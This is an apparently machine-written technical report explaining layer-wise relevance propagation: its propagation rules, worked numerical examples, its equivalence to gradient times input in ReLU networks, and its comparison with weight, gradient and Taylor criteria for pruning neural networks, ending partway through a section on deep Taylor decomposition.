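# Layer-wise relevance propagation: how it assigns relevance, how many reference samples it needs, and its use in model compression

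## What an attribution method computes and how networks are pruned

Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 as a way to explain individual predictions of a neural network. LRP takes one number that the network has produced for one input, such as the score for "cat" given a photograph, and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the hidden units and finally among the pixels. Because every hidden unit receives a score, researchers later also used LRP to decide which parts of a network they can delete. They need example inputs to do this, and it is not obvious how many.

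### Units, layers and filters

A feedforward network is a chain of layers through which numbers travel in one direction, from input to output. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and the number a unit puts out is its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation arriving from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The commonest choice in the image networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Writing $x_i$ for the activations below, $w_{ij}$ for the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ for the bias:

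$$x_j = \max\left(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2 and 1 through the weights 3 and −4, with a bias of 1. The sum is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, and the activation is also 3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −1 and the activation is zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and its raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, but so do logits of 12 and 11, so the size of the logits can't be recovered from the probabilities. LRP normally starts from the logit rather than the probability.

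Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small block of weights at every position of the picture. As *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) describes, the layer receives a stack of $n$ two-dimensional grids, called feature maps or channels. A filter is a block of $n \times k \times k$ weights, where $k$ is often 3. Sliding it across the stack produces one new feature map, so a layer with 64 filters outputs 64 maps.

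VGG-16, an image classifier often used in pruning experiments, has 4,224 filters in 13 convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers in which every unit has a weight for every unit in the layer below. It has roughly 138 million parameters and uses 15.5 billion arithmetic operations per image, according to *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019). The fully connected layers hold about 90% of the parameters but do less than 1% of the arithmetic, according to Li and colleagues. Pruning these layers can therefore shrink the model's file, but making the model faster requires removing filters.

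### How an output would change, and what it is made of

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the gradients for all inputs and hidden units in a single backward pass, so obtaining them takes little compute. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient as a measure of importance.

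*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this problem using a photograph that a network classifies as "scooter". Sensitivity analysis highlights empty street, because putting something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score, but the empty street is hardly what led the network to its answer. The gradient measures how the output would change, whereas a person looking at the picture usually wants to know what made up the output the network already gave. Decomposition methods address this question by giving each pixel $p$ a share $R_p$ of the score. They require the shares to add up to the score, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$, which is known as conservation.

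A linear model shows the difference between an input's gradient and its contribution. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for input $i$ is $w_i$ for every picture, while the contribution of that input is $w_i x_i$. With weights of 3 and 0.5 and inputs of 0 and 10, the output is 5, and all of it comes from the second input, although the first has a gradient six times as large. The sign of a contribution shows whether the input counts for or against the class. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example of a classifier of urban scenes, in which buildings should receive positive scores and trees negative ones.

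When a function is nonlinear, there may be more than one way to divide its output among the inputs. The same chapter gives the example $f(x, y) = x \cdot y$, where near the origin the two inputs matter only jointly. With inputs of 2 and 3 the output is 6, and any split that adds up to 6 satisfies conservation. A decomposition method therefore needs a rule for splitting, which someone has to choose. Samek and colleagues concede that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. Scores can add up to the output and still misdescribe the network, so researchers also check them by altering the parts with high scores and observing how the output changes.

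Broadly, an attribution method is any procedure that scores a model's inputs or internal parts by their contribution to an output. Pixel scores can be drawn as a heatmap, a coloured picture the same size as the input. LRP is a decomposition method whose propagation rules determine how each unit's score divides among the units that feed into it.

### From one prediction to a ranking of parts

A heatmap applies to a single input. The network may use a feature in one picture but not in another that also contains it, so it makes little sense to call a feature relevant in general. The relevance of a filter inside the network also depends on the input. For example, a filter that responds to fur may matter a great deal for a photograph of a dog but not at all for one of a lorry.

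Ranking the filters of the whole model therefore means scoring each of them on many inputs and combining the scores, usually by summing or averaging. The general procedure in Yeom and colleagues takes a trained network, a set of inputs on which to compute the scores, and, separately, training data for any later repair. The ranking depends on which inputs are chosen. Pictures of flowers produce a ranking of how useful the filters are for flowers, which may be what the user wants; Yeom and colleagues mention a user who needs only two of a network's ten outputs. But a small sample can also distort the ranking. If a handful of pictures happens to leave out an uncommon kind of flower, a filter that serves that kind can look useless.

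### Removing parts of a network

Pruning deletes weights or units from a network to save memory, energy or time. Finding the best set to delete is infeasible because $n$ removable parts allow $2^n$ combinations, as Rokh, Azarpeyvand and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPRUNN*. A simpler method is to switch off each part in turn and record how much worse the network does. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) call this the oracle in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. It still needs one evaluation on the dataset for every remaining part, so in practice people replace the measurement with a pruning criterion, a score that takes less computation.

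Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights regardless of their position in the network. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, used it to cut AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. The pruned matrices have zeros scattered through them, and ordinary hardware has trouble using these zeros to run faster. Rokh and colleagues note that speed improves little unless the pruning rate is high or the hardware is specialised.

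Structured pruning deletes whole units, most often filters. Removing a filter also removes its feature map and the weights in the next layer that apply to that map. The resulting network is smaller but otherwise ordinary, so it runs on ordinary hardware. The drawback is that a filter may contain a few important weights among many unimportant ones, and pruning removes them all. Li and colleagues removed 64% of the parameters and 34% of the arithmetic from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After retraining, the error was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before pruning. Reductions in arithmetic tend to overstate the speedup. Molchanov and colleagues reduced an AlexNet from 1.46 to 0.4 billion operations, but it ran only 1.9 times as fast on a desktop processor.

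Deleting parts of a network usually lowers its accuracy, and fine-tuning, which here means further training of what is left, restores some or all of it. Han and colleagues could remove half of AlexNet's connections without losing accuracy, or eight in nine if they retrained the network. The retraining took 173 hours, more than twice the 75 hours of the original training. Some users cannot retrain for that long, and others have too little data to retrain.

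Fine-tuning also makes pruning criteria harder to compare. The surviving weights adapt, so a network pruned by a mediocre ranking may end up as accurate as one pruned by a good ranking. For this reason, *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) treats pruning completed before any fine-tuning as the more robust test of a criterion. Accuracy before fine-tuning is the most direct evidence of a ranking's quality, though someone with the data and computing time to retrain anyway will care more about the accuracy afterwards.

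One-shot pruning ranks the parts of a network once and removes all those to be pruned at once. Iterative pruning removes a few, ranks the rest again and repeats. To delete 800,000 of a million weights, one-shot pruning removes them all together, whereas iterative pruning might take eight rounds of 100,000. Ranking again can help because a part's importance depends on which other parts remain. If two filters are nearly identical, the network can do without either one, but after one is removed it needs the other.

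*One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot and iterative pruning with the criterion and final size held fixed. For convolutional image networks, one-shot pruning generally did better until about 80% of the weights were removed, and iterative pruning did better beyond that. Iterative pruning worked better for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A small language model of 33 million parameters already deteriorated when one-shot pruning removed 10 to 20% of its parameters. All of these comparisons include retraining, and the one-shot networks were trained until they stopped improving, so the 80% figure does not apply to pruning without retraining.

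Pruning can be iterative without fine-tuning, although many papers use "iterative" to mean alternating between the two. In Yeom and colleagues' procedure, fine-tuning inside the loop is optional, so one can repeat the ranking and removal steps without changing any of the remaining weights.

### Weight, gradient and Taylor criteria

Studies of LRP as a pruning criterion compare it with three simpler scores. The simplest is weight magnitude. Li and colleagues add up the absolute values of all the weights in each filter and delete the filters with the smallest sums, because they reason that small weights tend to produce weak activations. In their tests, this worked better than deleting filters at random or deleting those with the largest sums. The method is convenient because it needs no example inputs, but it will therefore rank a filter with large weights highly even if that filter never responds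 to the user's own pictures.

The gradient criterion scores a unit by the size of the loss gradient at that unit. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers, and training reduces it. Yeom and colleagues adapted this criterion from *meProp* (Sun and colleagues, 2017), a training technique that keeps only the $k$ largest components of the gradient in a backward step and sets the rest to zero. As a guide to deletion, the criterion has the same defect as sensitivity analysis, because a gradient measures the effect of a small change to a unit rather than the effect of removing it.

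The first-order Taylor criterion, which Molchanov and colleagues proposed, estimates the effect of the deletion itself. Let $h$ be a unit's activation and $C(h)$ the loss. Deleting the unit sets $h$ to zero. If one pretends that the loss follows a straight line between the two points, then

$$C(0) \approx C(h) - h\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial h}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |C(0) - C(h)| \approx \left| h\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial h} \right|$$

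The Taylor score is thus the absolute value of activation times gradient. A unit with activation 4 and gradient 0.05 scores 0.2. A unit with activation 0 and gradient 0.5 scores 0, although the gradient criterion would score it ten times higher than the first unit. The Taylor score is correct here because removing a unit that outputs zero changes nothing for that input. A filter's score is calculated by averaging the product over all positions of the feature map, taking the absolute value, and then averaging over the example inputs.

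The estimate ignores curvature and treats the parts as if they were independent. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, discarded the first-order term because the gradient of the loss tends to zero in a fully trained network. Molchanov and colleagues reply that the term averages to zero because positive and negative values cancel across examples. They therefore take the absolute value for each example before averaging, so that the values no longer cancel and the average reflects how sensitive the loss is to the unit.

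They also compared the low-compute criteria with the oracle by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On a VGG-16 adapted to classify 200 bird species, the Taylor ranking within each layer correlated with the oracle at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.27 for weight magnitude. Across all layers at once, the raw Taylor scores correlated at only 0.14 because their scale varies with depth, but rescaling them within each layer raised the correlation to 0.73. On an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, the two criteria were nearly equal within layers, at 0.58 for Taylor and 0.57 for weight magnitude. Weight magnitude may be a fair guide to importance on the task the network was originally trained on, but a poor one after the network is adapted to a narrower task.

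In a linear model, activation times the gradient of the output equals the contribution $w_i x_i$ from the earlier example. The Taylor criterion is therefore more similar to LRP than the other two criteria are, but it uses the gradient of the loss, whereas LRP redistributes an output using its own rules.

### Reference samples and baselines

The gradient, Taylor and LRP criteria all need example inputs, known in the pruning literature as reference samples or reference data. Processing these samples takes computing time, and Janusz and colleagues observe that researchers often use only one or a few batches when a criterion requires a lot of computation.

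Writers on attribution use "reference" for something else as well. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) speaks of a "reference baseline", an input with which the method compares the one under study and which usually stands for the absence of features. Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, is the standard case. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, accumulates the gradients on the way, and multiplies by the distance:

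$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. For images the baseline could be an all-black picture, and for text a vector of zeros. Under a black baseline the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so each one gets a score of zero however much the network relied on it. Samek and colleagues use "reference point" in a related sense, for the point around which a function is expanded, and call it a root point when the output there is zero.

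Changing the baseline changes what the score of a single input means. Adding reference samples makes the average score more stable without changing the individual scores. A method can need both. For example, averaging integrated gradients over fifty photographs, all compared with the same black image, uses one baseline and fifty reference samples. From here on, "reference sample" means an example input used to rank the parts of a model, while "baseline" and "root point" refer to points of comparison.

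## 2015: the first propagation rules, with a worked example

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, published in *PLOS ONE* in July 2015. They treat a classifier as a function $f$ whose output is positive if the object is present, negative if it is absent, and zero if the classifier is maximally uncertain. The sign of a pixel's relevance therefore shows whether the pixel counts for or against the object.

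Bach and colleagues wanted a method that works on a classifier someone else has already trained, without retraining it and without labels showing which pixels belong to the object. The method also had to cover both neural networks and bag-of-words models, which count how often certain small visual patterns occur in a picture and pass the counts to a support vector machine. Bag-of-words models were still popular in 2015, and in the group's experience they did well when there were few training pictures.

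One way to get pixel scores is a Taylor expansion around a root point $x_0$ close to $x$:

$$R_p = (x - x_0)_p \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(x_0), \qquad f(x_0) = 0$$

Finding $x_0$ is difficult. A search near $x$ can end at a picture that a person can't tell apart from $x$, and the resulting scores are then uninformative. A straight line from $x$ to a picture of another class passes through images that resemble no natural photograph. LRP avoids these problems because it doesn't need a second picture.

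### Conservation and the backward pass

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints, and any procedure that satisfies them counts as LRP. The main constraint is conservation, which here has to hold in every layer and not only for the pixels (the superscript gives the layer):

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)}$$

Conservation alone does not determine the signs of the scores. Suppose two inputs of a linear model contribute 5 and −3, for an output of 2. Splitting the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions gives scores of 1.25 and 0.75. These add up to the output, but the second input gets a positive score even though it reduced the output. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind.

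The backward pass can be described as a series of messages. A unit $j$ sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to each unit $i$ that feeds into it. The messages a unit sends must add up to its relevance, and its relevance must equal the sum of the messages it receives. If both conditions hold everywhere, the total relevance is the same in all layers.

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, during which the software stores all activations. The chosen output unit receives its score as relevance, and the other output units receive zero. Each unit in the top layer divides its relevance among its inputs, and each unit in the layer below adds up the relevance it receives. These two steps repeat layer by layer down to the pixels.

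### The basic rule, biases and small sums

It remains to choose how a unit divides its relevance. In the following, $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, or its value if it is an input, and $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ is the sum that unit $j$ computes before its nonlinear function. The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to that sum. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

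$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Later authors also call it the z-rule or LRP-0. If a contribution has the opposite sign to the sum, the message has the opposite sign to $R_j$, so the input receives negative relevance when $R_j$ is positive. The nonlinear function affects the result only through the activations and the relevance passed down from the layer above, so the rule also applies to functions that have no derivative.

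The basic rule conserves relevance exactly only if there are no biases. Take the unit from the earlier section with contributions of 6 and −4, a bias of 1 and a sum of 3, and let its relevance be 3. The messages are 6 and −4, which add up to 2, and the bias has absorbed the remaining 1. In general,

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

With a negative bias and a positive sum, the messages add up to more than $R_j$. Bach and colleagues let the user spread the missing or surplus amount over the inputs but do not require it.

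A second difficulty arises when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with relevance 1 receives contributions of 5 and −4.99, its sum is 0.01 and the messages are 500 and −499. They add up to 1, as they should, but both are enormous compared with the relevance they divide. The ε rule limits this by adding a small positive constant to the size of the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

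where $\mathrm{sign}(0)$ counts as 1. With ε = 0.1, the messages in the example shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. Their total is now only 0.09, so the stabiliser has absorbed 91% of the relevance. A larger ε absorbs more, and a very large one absorbs nearly everything.

### The αβ rule and the sign of β

The third rule avoids small denominators by treating positive and negative contributions separately. Writing $z_j^+$ for the sum of the positive contributions and $z_j^-$ for the sum of the negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign, Bach and colleagues give

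$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Both fractions are positive, since the second divides one negative number by another, so the sign of β determines whether inputs that lowered the sum get negative relevance. Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 in their experiments. With these values, a unit with relevance 1 passes a total of 2 to the inputs that raised its sum and a total of −1 to those that lowered it, even if the two groups nearly cancelled.

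Samek and colleagues later put a minus in front of β and required α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2, β = 1. This report uses their convention from here on, except where it labels values as the 2015 ones. The two conventions are the same when β = 0.

When β is above zero, the rule conserves relevance only if each unit receives both positive and negative contributions. If a unit receives only positive ones, the second fraction becomes zero divided by zero. Software that treats this fraction as zero will pass on twice the unit's relevance when α = 2, unless it handles the case separately.

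The setting α = 1, β = 0 has no such problem. It ignores negative contributions and divides all relevance among the positive ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} R_j$$

Samek and colleagues leave the bias out of the denominator in this form. They point out that Excitation Backprop, another attribution method, uses the same formula, and that deep Taylor decomposition, a theoretical account that followed the first rules, gives the same formula for ReLU networks.

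### One network under two rules

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU hidden units, a linear output and no biases:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 2x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2$$

For the input $x = (1, 2)$ the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the output is 2.

The output has relevance 2 and receives contributions of 3 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$. The basic rule divides each contribution by their sum, 2, and multiplies it by the output's relevance, also 2, which gives $h_1$ a relevance of 3 and $h_2$ a relevance of −1. Unit $h_1$ received 1 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Unit $h_2$ received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ gets 1 − 2 = −1 and $x_2$ gets 2 + 1 = 3.

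With α = 1 and β = 0, $h_1$ gets all the relevance of 2 and $h_2$ gets nothing, because only $h_1$ contributed positively to the output. The relevance of $h_1$ is then split between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 1 to 2, so $x_1$ gets 2/3 and $x_2$ gets 4/3.

| Part | Value | Basic rule | α = 1, β = 0 | Fall in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
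| $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 3 | 4/3 | 3 |

Both rules give a total of 2 in each layer, but they assign $x_1$ opposite signs. $x_1$ adds 1 to the output through $h_1$ and subtracts 2 through $h_2$, and the basic rule gives it the net value of $-1$. The other rule assigns no relevance to $h_2$ in the first step, so none can reach $x_1$ through it. A user who reads the sign of a pixel as evidence for or against a class would draw opposite conclusions from the two heatmaps, and conservation can't determine which one to believe.

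The last column shows the effect of removing each part. Deleting $h_2$ raises the output from 2 to 3, although its relevance under α = 1, β = 0 is zero. The basic rule gives the correct size and direction for both hidden units because the output is a linear function of them. It fails for $x_1$, whose score implies that setting this input to zero should raise the output by 1. Instead, the sum in $h_2$ becomes −1, the ReLU sets the unit to zero, and the output stays at 2. The second rule does not predict the effect of removing either input.

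Both rules rank $h_2$ below $h_1$, so they would lead to the same pruning choice here. In a larger network the zero could matter more, because it would rank $h_2$ equal to units that were inactive for this input, even though removing $h_2$ would affect the output differently from removing one of those units. Whether a higher output is harmful depends on the class. If $f$ is the score of the correct class, deleting $h_2$ looks like an improvement for this picture, but the same unit may keep the score low for pictures of other classes.

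### The basic rule is gradient times input

The example's output simplifies to $f = -x_1 + 1.5x_2$ when both hidden units are active. The gradient is (−1, 1.5), and multiplying it by the input (1, 2) gives (−1, 3), the same scores as the basic rule. The two methods agree for every ReLU network without biases.

To see why, suppose that in some layer the relevance of each unit equals its activation times the gradient of the output, $R_j = a_j\, \partial f / \partial a_j$. This is true at the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU unit has $z_j = a_j$, so the basic rule gives the layer below

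$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j} \cdot a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

The activations $a_j$ cancel, and the remaining sum is the chain rule of ordinary backpropagation. Inactive units contribute nothing to either side, because their activation and gradient are zero. The property therefore carries over from each layer to the one below, down to the inputs.

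Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues published this derivation in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), a year after LRP appeared. Kindermans and colleagues, including LRP co-inventor Klaus-Robert Müller, gave a proof by induction in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016). Both results cover max-pooling, a layer that passes on the largest of several activations.

The cancellation also makes small sums much less of a problem. A unit with a sum of 0.01 can only have a relevance of 1 if the gradient at that unit is 100. Normally its relevance is also small, so the large messages don't arise. Shrikumar and colleagues conclude that multiplying the gradient by the input gives the result of the ε rule as ε approaches zero, without the numerical instability.

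Biases do not break the equivalence if the denominator includes them, but they do break conservation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that for a ReLU network

$$f(x) = \sum_p x_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

where the second sum runs over all biases. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and the first sum equals $f(x)$ exactly. With biases, the pixel scores miss the second sum. Srinivas and Fleuret count the constants that normalisation layers add as biases too, and they observed that these are often much larger than the ordinary ones. The shortfall in a practical network may therefore be considerable.

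Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to other nonlinear functions. When ε is negligible, the ε rule is backpropagation with the slope $g'(z)$ of each nonlinear function $g$ replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For an active ReLU, both are 1. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is an S-shaped function that passes through the origin, so its ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. The sigmoid is also S-shaped but equals 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In tests on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that the relevance in sigmoid networks was concentrated on a few pixels. Bach and colleagues had justified their rule for ReLU and tanh, which both equal zero at $z = 0$.

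### How new the method was

Bach and colleagues wrote that derivatives at the prediction point are "not useful for achieving our aim", and they called LRP the more general principle because it does not require a smooth function. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) repeated that the method does not use gradients. The algorithm indeed does not use them, but in a ReLU network the basic rule gives the same numbers as the gradient multiplied by the input. Bach and colleagues' criticism of derivatives holds for the gradient by itself, but they did not discuss its product with the input.

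For any single input, a ReLU network computes the same result as some linear function, and Kindermans and colleagues point out that the basic rule correctly decomposes that function. The equivalence therefore doesn't make the scores wrong, but it means that for these networks the basic rule added a new derivation and interpretation without producing new heatmaps. The claim to generality holds for models without usable gradients, including some of the bag-of-words models. For ordinary image networks, the αβ rule and the ε rule with a large ε give the new results because they depart from the gradient.

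The departures have practical effects. *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022) uses the ε rule in the top layer and β = 0 in the convolutional layers, the latter for cleaner heatmaps and robustness to gradient shattering, where the gradients of a deep network change erratically between similar inputs. Even a modest ε can be useful. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024), which trains networks to match given heatmaps, uses the ε rule partly because, in earlier work on suppressing reliance on image backgrounds, training converged better with it than with the basic rule or gradient times input.

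Multiplying by the input has its own drawback. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) traces the noise in basic-rule heatmaps to parts of the input that cancel out during the forward pass. Two noisy pixels may contribute 4 and −4 to a sum and cancel out, but the heatmap still shows both. Kindermans and colleagues added increasing noise to handwritten digits and found that the basic-rule heatmaps, crisp at first, deteriorated, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. Some of the initial crispness came from the background pixels being zero. Citing earlier evidence that noise decreases in higher layers, they consider the rule reliable there and advise caution in lower layers. This is somewhat reassuring for pruning, which needs scores for hidden units rather than pixels, but less so for the filters nearest the input.

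The equivalence also matters when comparing pruning criteria. Under the basic rule, a hidden unit's relevance in a ReLU network is its activation times the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation. This is the Taylor score, except that it uses the logit instead of the loss and keeps the sign. Any further benefit of LRP for pruning would have to come from the other propagation rules.

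### The experiments

Most of Bach and colleagues' evidence consists of heatmaps. The simplest case used synthetic pictures of polygons and circles. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on tiles of 102 by 102 pixels to detect whether a tile contained a polygon, without giving it the polygon's location. To compute the heatmaps, they used the Taylor method for the classifier's top layer and LRP for the layers below. For a larger test picture, they averaged the heatmaps of overlapping tiles. Pixels near polygons had positive relevance, those near circles weakly negative, and those in empty areas close to zero. This is a fair but small check, because the difference between the classes is known in advance.

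The second bag-of-words experiment used photographs from PASCAL VOC 2009, an image recognition competition. Heatmaps for the class "person" highlighted faces and hands. Those for "aeroplane" highlighted blue sky but gave negative scores to the tails of the planes. In one cat picture, wood and plaster with a fur-like texture also scored positively. These findings about the classifier seem plausible, particularly the one about the sky, which others had already suspected. But Bach and colleagues inferred them from selected examples and did not test, for instance, whether replacing the sky changed the score.

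Bach and colleagues applied LRP to a larger neural network, a ready-made model from the Caffe software package that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The heatmaps marked the comb of a rooster and the red spots of a black widow spider. For a tabby cat, they also marked the road beneath it, which had a similar colour and texture. Two pictures of toilet paper, which the network had given low scores, produced no useful heatmap. In a photograph of a table lamp, LRP assigned little relevance to the heavily patterned wallpaper, which Bach and colleagues took as evidence that the method does more than detect edges.

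They ran this network with ε = 0.01, with ε = 100, and with the αβ rule at α = 2, β = −1 in the 2015 notation. The small ε gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, while the large ε gave coarser and more positive maps. They argue that this happens because ε multiplies each message by $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$, which weakens units with small sums most. Small sums often arise when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and these near-cancellations also produce much of the negative relevance. They say they checked this argument on only a few images.

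The measurements are all on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Bach and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 units each, the best of which classified 99.2% of digits correctly. They coded black as 1 and white as −1 so that blank areas could also count as evidence. In the heatmaps, the gap at the top of a 4 was strong evidence for a 4 and against a 9, which would have a stroke there. If white had been 0, the basic rule would have given every blank pixel a relevance of zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) describes this as an obvious bias of the ε rule and recommends special rules for the input layer.

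Bach and colleagues tested the relevance scores by switching pixels between black and white in order of relevance and recording the network's prediction, a method they called pixel flipping. When they flipped the most relevant pixels first, the prediction for the correct digit fell quickly, both for the roughly 2,000 threes and fours in the test set and on average over all ten digits. It fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. They also plotted flips in random order for comparison. In another test, they computed relevance for a wrong class and flipped the pixels that counted against it. At some intermediate stages, the network classified threes as eights, but its prediction of nine for the fours rose only moderately.

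Pixel flipping shows that LRP's ranking of pixels carries information about what the network uses. Bach and colleagues compared this ranking only with near-zero and random orders, so the test does not show that LRP ranks pixels better than another attribution method would. They also concede that digits slightly favour their method, because the task is easy to learn and people and networks may solve it in similar ways. The network in this test used ReLU units, and they computed its heatmaps with the basic rule, so the later proofs imply that they measured the performance of gradient times input.

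Samek and colleagues later reported that, on ImageNet photographs, disturbing the regions that LRP marked as most relevant lowered the class score faster than disturbing those marked by sensitivity analysis, which uses the gradient alone. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of pixels and compared the change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. On Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier, all the gradient-based methods they tested, including the ε rule, were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class, which Bach and colleagues had meant the sign of a score to show.

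Bach and colleagues listed several open questions. LRP distributes relevance one layer at a time, so relevance might reach a dead end in a lower layer and scatter at random. They had no analytical reason for dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions, and described their rules as heuristic. They also did not know how best to judge a heatmap other than by eye, and offered pixel flipping as a starting point.

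## 2016 to 2019: a theoretical basis and a rule for each kind of layer

Bach and colleagues could not explain why relevance should be divided in proportion to contributions. Montavon, Bach and colleagues offered a derivation in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; journal version 2017). Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, applies a Taylor expansion to each unit instead of to the whole network.

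Expanding the whole network at once adds little. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking the input almost to zero keeps it in the region where the network is linear, and so provides a root point. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives the resulting scores, which equal the gradient times the input, as they do under the basic rule.

### Expanding a single unit

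Suppose the relevance of a unit $j$ equals its activation. This holds for the output unit, and also for hidden units whose activations the network simply adds up to get the score. Relevance is then a function of the activations $a_i$ in the layer below:

$$R_j(a) = \max\left(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\right)$$

For an active unit, choose a root point $\tilde a$ on the boundary where the sum reaches zero. Between $a$ and $\tilde a$ the function is a straight line with slopes $w_{ij}$, so the first-order terms account for all the relevance:

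$$R_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,(a_i - \tilde a_i)$$

Each term is the share of one input. Many points lie on the boundary, so Montavon and colleagues start from $a$ and move in a chosen direction $v$ until they reach it. Working out the distance and substituting it gives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k v_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Choosing a propagation rule now means choosing a direction in which to search for the root point. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so when they are the inputs, the root point shouldn't contain negative values either. Montavon and colleagues therefore lower only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same proportion, so that $v_i = a_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. Lowering these inputs to zero would leave only the negative contributions and the bias. If the bias is zero or less, their sum cannot be positive, so the path must reach the boundary.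 Inserting this $v$ gives the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which the 2015 paper had introduced without this justification.

For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −4, and a bias of −1 has a sum of 1 and a relevance of 1. The directions below lead to different root points, which give the inputs different shares of that relevance.

| Rule | Direction | Root point | Shares of the two inputs |
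|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 3 and −2 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (1.5, 0.875) | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | (2, 0) | (1.67, 1) | 1 and 0 |
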